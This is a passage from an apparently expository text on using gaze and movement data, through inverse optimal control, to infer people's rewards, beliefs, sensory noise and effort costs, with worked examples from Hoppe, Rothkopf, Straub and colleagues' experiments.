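Gaze can help choose between two explanations of the same actions only if they give the person different reasons to look. Under Sprague and Ballard's rule, that reason is the reward the person would lose by acting without looking. Adding a potential Φ doesn't change this loss, because it lowers the expected value by the average of Φ over the possible states whether or not the person looks. The table illustrates this with the earlier example of a walker who is unsure whether the way ahead is clear. It gives the walker's action values before and after adding a potential of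 3 when the way is clear and −1 when it is blocked.

| Action | Clear, before | Blocked, before | Clear, after | Blocked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 10 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Turn | 8 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

With the same 30 per cent chance of an obstacle, turning without looking is now worth 6.2 and looking first is worth 7.6. The difference is still 1.4, so the walker has as much reason to look as before.

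Gaze can't determine the scale of reward by itself, but it can help if the researcher knows what looking costs. Suppose the walker would pay up to 14 cents to see whether the way is clear. A loss of 1.4 units then corresponds to 14 cents, so one unit is worth 10 cents.

Gaze data can't rule out that a person wants to spill the coffee but always acts against that wish. Looking is also a choice, so this person would also choose where to look against their own wishes, and their gaze would match that of someone who wants to avoid a spill and acts on that wish. We can read the monkeys' blinks at air-puff patterns as a sign of dislike only because we assume that animals blink at threats rather than rewards.

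The ambiguities that gaze can reduce are about what the person is using and what they know. Gaze helped with the ladle between the bowl and the plate because a person placing it by the bowl needs to know where the bowl is. It can also help distinguish indifference from a mistake. Suppose a student in the virtual room walks into a red cube, and at first it is equally likely that they don't mind hitting cubes or that they didn't know it was there. Say that students who don't mind look at the cube beforehand half the time, while students who hit it by mistake look only 10 per cent of the time. If this student never looked at it, the probability of a mistake rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64, and if they did look, it falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17.

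Models that estimate beliefs along with reward use this kind of evidence. The result depends on the two percentages, which are based on the assumptions that students who look at a cube usually notice it and that students who mind hitting cubes usually avoid the ones they notice. A researcher could test the first assumption by stopping students after a collision and asking whether they had seen the cube, though the test would rely on their answers being accurate.

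## Estimating beliefs, noise and costs together with reward

To tell indifference from a mistake, as with the student who walked into a red cube, some researchers model the person as acting in a POMDP, on beliefs formed from noisy observations. They then look for the combination of beliefs, sensory noise, movement variability and costs (negative rewards) that makes the whole record of behaviour most likely. This approach is called inverse optimal control.

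This approach does not overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because it assumes that people do what is best given their beliefs. But if that assumption is roughly right, it can separate explanations that would look the same without a model of what the person knows.

### Inverting a POMDP

In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) distinguish the person's problem, acting well on an uncertain belief, from the researcher's problem, explaining the actions. The researcher sees only where the body and the surrounding objects really are, and the person's observations, beliefs and intended movements are hidden.

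Suppose someone in a dim room reaches for a light switch 10 centimetres to the right of their hand. They expect it to be straight ahead, with a typical error of 5 centimetres, and a glimpse of the switch has the same typical error. The best belief gives expectation and glimpse equal weight, so on average the hand goes 5 centimetres to the right. Someone who sees the switch perfectly but dislikes stretching might also stop at 5 centimetres, because this minimises

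cost = (distance from the switch)² + (distance stretched)²

Both people's first movements average 5 centimetres. With more glimpses, the uncertain person's hand gets closer to the switch, reaching an average of 6.7 centimetres after two glimpses and 8 after four, while the other person's hand stays at 5.

To use such differences, the researcher calculates how probable the whole sequence of positions x is under a proposed set of costs and noise levels:

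P(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Each factor depends on all the earlier positions, because those positions are evidence of what the person believes. Straub and colleagues' program therefore keeps a running estimate of the belief. It first works out how someone with the proposed costs and noise should act and update their beliefs. Then, at every step, it predicts the next position and the next belief together, records how probable the observed position was, and uses that position to correct its estimate of the belief.

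Suppose the uncertain person's hand lands at 8 centimetres. The program had estimated the person's belief at 5, with a typical variation of 2.5 because glimpses differ. If the hand's imprecision is also 2.5, the program attributes half of the extra 3 centimetres to the belief and raises its estimate to 6.5. Its prediction for the hand after the next glimpse rises from 6.7 to 7.7. The program repeats the calculation with other costs and noise levels until it finds those that make the record most probable.

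The researcher has to supply the form of every equation: how the body moves, how observations depend on the true state, what the person initially believes and which things have a cost. The program then estimates the numbers in them. It can infer how much the person dislikes stretching, but it can't infer that they are avoiding a cobweb near the switch unless the researcher has included a cost for touching it.

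### The cost of a gaze shift

Researchers have used this approach to estimate the cost of shifting gaze, among other costs. Everyday tasks are poorly suited to measuring it. Hoppe (2019), in *Eye movements in dynamic environments*, points out that researchers usually don't know the statistics of the surroundings or all of the person's goals, and that the calculations are generally intractable. David Hoppe and Constantin Rothkopf therefore designed a simple task with known timing, which they reported in 2016.

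Rothkopf and Hayhoe describe an experiment in which people watched two places on a screen for a brief event that could happen once per trial, at either place. The event duration at each place stayed fixed within a block of 20 trials. People began each block by watching both places equally. As they learned the durations, they spent longer looking at the place with the shorter events, which are easier to miss. Over the trials, they got better at detecting short events and slightly worse at detecting long ones.

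Hoppe and Rothkopf added parts to a model one at a time to see which were needed. They began with uncertainty about elapsed time, which grows in proportion to that time, then added the natural variability of fixation durations, a cost for each gaze shift, and a minimum fixation duration, in that order. The complete model explained the data best. The estimated cost of a gaze shift was stable across conditions and participants. People gave up about 1.55 percentage points of detection probability to avoid one gaze shift.

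This cost explains why people got worse at the easy version. Suppose one more shift would raise the chance of detecting a short event from 60 to 65 per cent, but the chance of detecting a long one only from 95 to 96 per cent. The shift is worth the effort only for the short event. People who have learned that events are long can therefore save effort by switching less, though they will miss a few events as a result. A researcher whose model left out the cost might conclude that they had lost interest in the task.

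The model also predicted how quickly people would change their strategy, using only their known uncertainty about time and no extra fitted parameters. This is better evidence for the model than the fit itself. But the cost is inferred from behaviour, so it may include anything that makes people reluctant to switch. The model accounts for the loss of vision during a saccade separately, as a higher chance of missing the event. Rothkopf and Hayhoe suggest testing whether the cost changes with the distance between the two places or when people do a mental task at the same time.

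The cost is relative to the value of detecting an event, so it doesn't set an absolute scale for reward. If a shift takes a fixed effort and people detect events only for money, doubling the payment should halve the cost from 1.55 to about 0.8 percentage points. If the cost stayed at 1.55, that would suggest that people switch at a habitual rate instead of weighing effort against reward.

Hoppe reports a similar trade-off for blinking, which also interrupts vision. People learned when events were likely and timed their blinks to miss fewer of them. A model that weighed the urge to blink against the risk of missing something predicted how each person's intervals between blinks varied.

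Other models of picture viewing and visual search also include such costs. *Improving saliency models' predictions of the next fixation with humans' intrinsic cost* (Kadner, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) combined saliency models with a measured cost of gaze shifts to better predict the next fixation. *Cost-sensitive Bayesian control policy in human active sensing* (Ahmad, Huang and Yu, 2014) modelled searchers who minimise the combined cost of delays, errors and eye movements. This model matched people's searches better than earlier models that maximised the information gained or the probability of being right after the next look.

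### Planning two looks ahead

An estimate of cost also depends on how far ahead the researcher assumes people plan. Hoppe and Rothkopf (2019), in *Multi-step planning of eye movements in visual search*, tested how far ahead people plan by giving 16 participants time for one or two saccades to find a target in an irregular shape. Participants could see the target only within 6.5 degrees of where they were looking. They did 100 trials in a row with the same time limit, so they knew in advance how many saccades they could make.

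The researchers compared a planning model, which chooses both looks together, with a one-step model. They generated many random shapes and kept four. For two of these, the models predicted the same first look. For the other two, the planning model predicted that people with two looks would aim the first one somewhere else.

People's first looks differed between the time limits only for the two shapes where the planning model predicted a difference. The shift was in the predicted direction, but slightly smaller than predicted. The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. They regard a difference of more than 4.6 as decisive, and the difference was 139 in favour of the planning model. Even with nothing fitted to the data, the planning model scored better by 59 than the one-step model with all its refinements.

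A researcher who assumes that people choose one look at a time would misjudge what they want. Suppose a look at the middle of a shape covers 60 per cent of the places where the target could be, and a second look at either end adds 20, for a total of 80. Looking at the left part and then the right part covers 45 per cent each time, for a total of 90, so a person who plans both looks starts on the left. The researcher would think this person gave up 15 percentage points on the first look for no reason. If the left part is also 6 degrees closer to where the eyes started, the researcher could explain the choice by a dislike of long saccades equivalent to 2.5 points per degree, when the person may only want to find the target.

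The same thing happened with the real data, though the effect was smaller. The planning model estimated that people would give up 0.34 percentage points of detection to shorten a saccade by one degree, while the one-step model estimated 0.69 from the same looks. The wrong assumption about planning doubled the estimate.

This is stronger evidence of planning than Yang and colleagues had for ordinary search, because the experimenters changed the number of looks and predicted where the first one should move. However, the experiment involved at most two looks, and the display hid targets that people might normally notice in peripheral vision. Hoppe and Rothkopf also analysed only 2,313 of the 6,400 trials. Excluding trials that contained a target was reasonable, because finding it changes what people do next. But they also excluded trials with the wrong number of saccades and, for the two shapes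 on which the models agreed, trials in which people used a less common strategy.

### Following a moving target

*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) estimates people's costs and beliefs from how they followed a blurred spot with a computer mouse. The spot moved at random, and the cursor lagged behind it. A person may have lagged because they couldn't see the spot well, found fast movements tiring, or expected the spot to move differently from how it did.

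The researchers compared four models, each more general than the one before. The simplest includes only uncertainty about where the spot is. The next adds uncertainty about the cursor and variability in the person's movements. Another adds a cost of effort, so that the person minimises

the sum, over all moments, of (distance from cursor to spot)² + c × (size of the movement)²

The most general model also allows for the person being wrong about how the spot moves. If their beliefs are correct and their effort cost is zero, fitting the general model can show this, because it includes the simpler models as special cases.

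The researchers first tested the method on data simulated from 200 sets of known values. With two minutes of tracking data, the program's 95 per cent range for perceptual uncertainty ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. In an earlier simulation of a standard vision test, in which people make hundreds of either-or choices, 20 minutes of data gave a range of 0.6 to 1.6. When the simulated people disliked effort, the models without a cost of effort overestimated their perceptual uncertainty.

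Straub and Rothkopf then reanalysed recordings of three people. The most general model predicted the data best for all three. According to its estimates, two participants behaved as if the spot had some momentum, although it had none. These false beliefs are plausible, but the researchers had no separate measurement of what the participants believed.

They did have a separate measurement of how well the participants saw, from an either-or test with the same spots. Estimates from tracking rose and fell with those from the test but were too high. In 2022 the researchers reported that, except at the lowest contrast, the general model's estimates were 1.20 times those from the test, and the simplest model's were 1.73 times. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, doubled these figures to 2.39 and 3.46, because their code had multiplied by the square root of 2 instead of dividing by it. At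 the lowest contrast, the figures are 4.40 and 5.87.

The general model is still closer to the test than the simplest model is, but the agreement is much weaker than it first seemed. Some gap is expected, because different vision tests often disagree. The researchers suggest that people may give up following a very faint spot they can still see, or take longer to gather information about it. If the model leaves out something like this, its estimates of cost and belief could be wrong too. Simulations can't reveal such a problem, because the simulated people have only the properties the researchers gave them.

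Straub and Rothkopf also applied the models to gaze recordings of one person, two monkeys and a marmoset following moving patterns. The most general model again did best.

### Going to the light to see or because it is pleasant

The program Straub and colleagues published in 2023 extends the method to more complicated movements, such as those of a jointed arm. They tested it on four simulated tasks. For each task, they chose 100 sets of values for the cost of effort, the cost of still moving at the end, movement noise and observation noise, and simulated 50 movements per set. They compared the program with an earlier kind of inverse reinforcement learning that doesn't model what the person can see. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true value.

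| Simulated task | Program that models beliefs | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 11 | 93 |
| Walking to a target | 31 | 199 |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 12 | 221 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 41 | 382 |

Modelling beliefs made a large difference, although the new program also had the advantage that the simulated people acted much as it assumed.

Another test addressed whether someone does something to learn or because they like it. A simulated walker has to reach a target in a dark room with a light on one side. The walker's estimate of its own position has a typical error of 0.2 times its distance from the light, so the error is 1 metre at 5 metres and 20 centimetres at 1 metre. The walker first goes to the light, away from the target, to find out where it is, and then turns back, so an observer could easily conclude, mistakenly, that it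 likes the light.

Straub and colleagues included both explanations in the cost function:

cost = (final distance from the target)² + the sum, over all steps, of [½ × (effort)² + c × (distance from the light)²]

A walker with c at 0 goes to the light only to see better, while one with a positive c also likes being there. The researchers simulated 100 walks with c at 0. Their program estimated both c and the uncertainty close to their true values, so it attributed the detour to poor vision. The earlier method identified the target correctly but attributed the detour to a liking for that side of the room.

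This was a demanding test, because in another simulation the walker took much the same route when it also liked the light. The program probably had to rely on finer details, such as how the walker corrected its course after reaching the light, when it could see. A walker that had misjudged its position would have to correct by a different amount each time, whereas one that had known its position all along would not.

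The same reasoning could apply to gaze, since a person may look at something to learn about it or because they enjoy seeing it. Daddaoua and colleagues' monkeys seemed to do both when they searched for a sign of juice. But the researchers who tested the program used only simulated walkers, whose true motives they knew. With a person or a monkey, they would need another way to check the program's answer, such as providing the same information without the need to look and seeing whether the looking continues.

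### The assumption of optimal behaviour

All these methods assume that people act optimally given their beliefs, costs and noise, but some experiments on visual search cast doubt on this. In *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets* (Morvan and Maloney, 2012), people searched among three items. The best place to look changed abruptly when the items were far enough apart or, in a second experiment, when their size passed a certain point, but none of the participants changed strategy.

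Hoppe and Rothkopf suggest that some apparent failures of this kind may come from comparing people with a one-step model when they were planning ahead. Planning doesn't obviously explain why nobody responded to the spacing, though. *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy* points to other factors ideal models leave out, such as limited memory and the cost of saccades.

Adding limits and costs makes the models more realistic, but it also makes the assumption of optimality harder to test, because a researcher with enough freedom to choose the costs could make almost any behaviour optimal. For example, if a person always looks left first out of habit, a model could explain this by assigning a cost to looking right. One safeguard is to estimate the costs in one situation and use them to predict behaviour in another. Straub and Rothkopf did something similar with recordings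 of people following a target with a finger. They fitted the models to four kinds of target movement and tested them on a fifth, which the most general model predicted best.

Straub and colleagues' program is also limited in the beliefs it can represent, because it models each belief as a bell curve around one most likely value. Someone who thinks their keys are either in the kitchen or in the bedroom has a belief with two peaks, but a single bell curve would make the hall between them the most likely place. The researchers expect inaccurate results in such cases. They also warn that ambiguous solutions become more likely as the number of unknown values grows.

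### From laboratory tasks to natural ones

In 2025, Rothkopf and Hayhoe wrote that researchers had not yet applied these methods to extended natural tasks, and that it was unclear whether they would work on such complex data. Forward models, which predict behaviour from given costs and noise, have made more progress. Rothkopf and Hayhoe describe a forward model of people walking to three objects in turn and then back to the first one's location. With a single set of parameter values, it predicted the routes and errors in three earlier studies from different laboratories.

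Another forward model simulates an outfielder catching a ball. The fielder has to divide their gaze between the ball and the ground ahead, because looking at one makes them less certain about the other. For a ball that comes from behind, the model predicts the fielder will switch between the two. Fitting such a model to recordings of real fielders could show how much uncertainty about the ball they accept to see where they are running.

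*Study protocol TransTAM* describes a plan to use the tracking method on people with emotional disorders. The study would estimate their movement variability, costs of effort and beliefs from a few minutes of following a target. Earlier research has found that physical effort feels more burdensome to people with major depression. A patient who follows the target sluggishly might find effort burdensome, see the target less well or expect it to move less, and the method would try to tell these explanations apart.

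Rothkopf's group has continued to study gaze in controlled tasks. *Gaze Reveals How Task Demands Shape Learning from Demonstrations* (Ibs, Tegtmeier and Rothkopf, 2026) uses a navigation game to investigate where people look when they learn by watching someone else.

Researchers already have suitable recordings of people walking on rough ground. To estimate a walker's fear of falling from these recordings, they would also need equations for how clearly the walker sees each foothold, how quickly memory of it fades, how precisely the foot lands and how much energy each step takes. If the equations ignored how memory fades, a walker who looked at a stone twice because they had forgotten its shape could seem more afraid of falling than they were.
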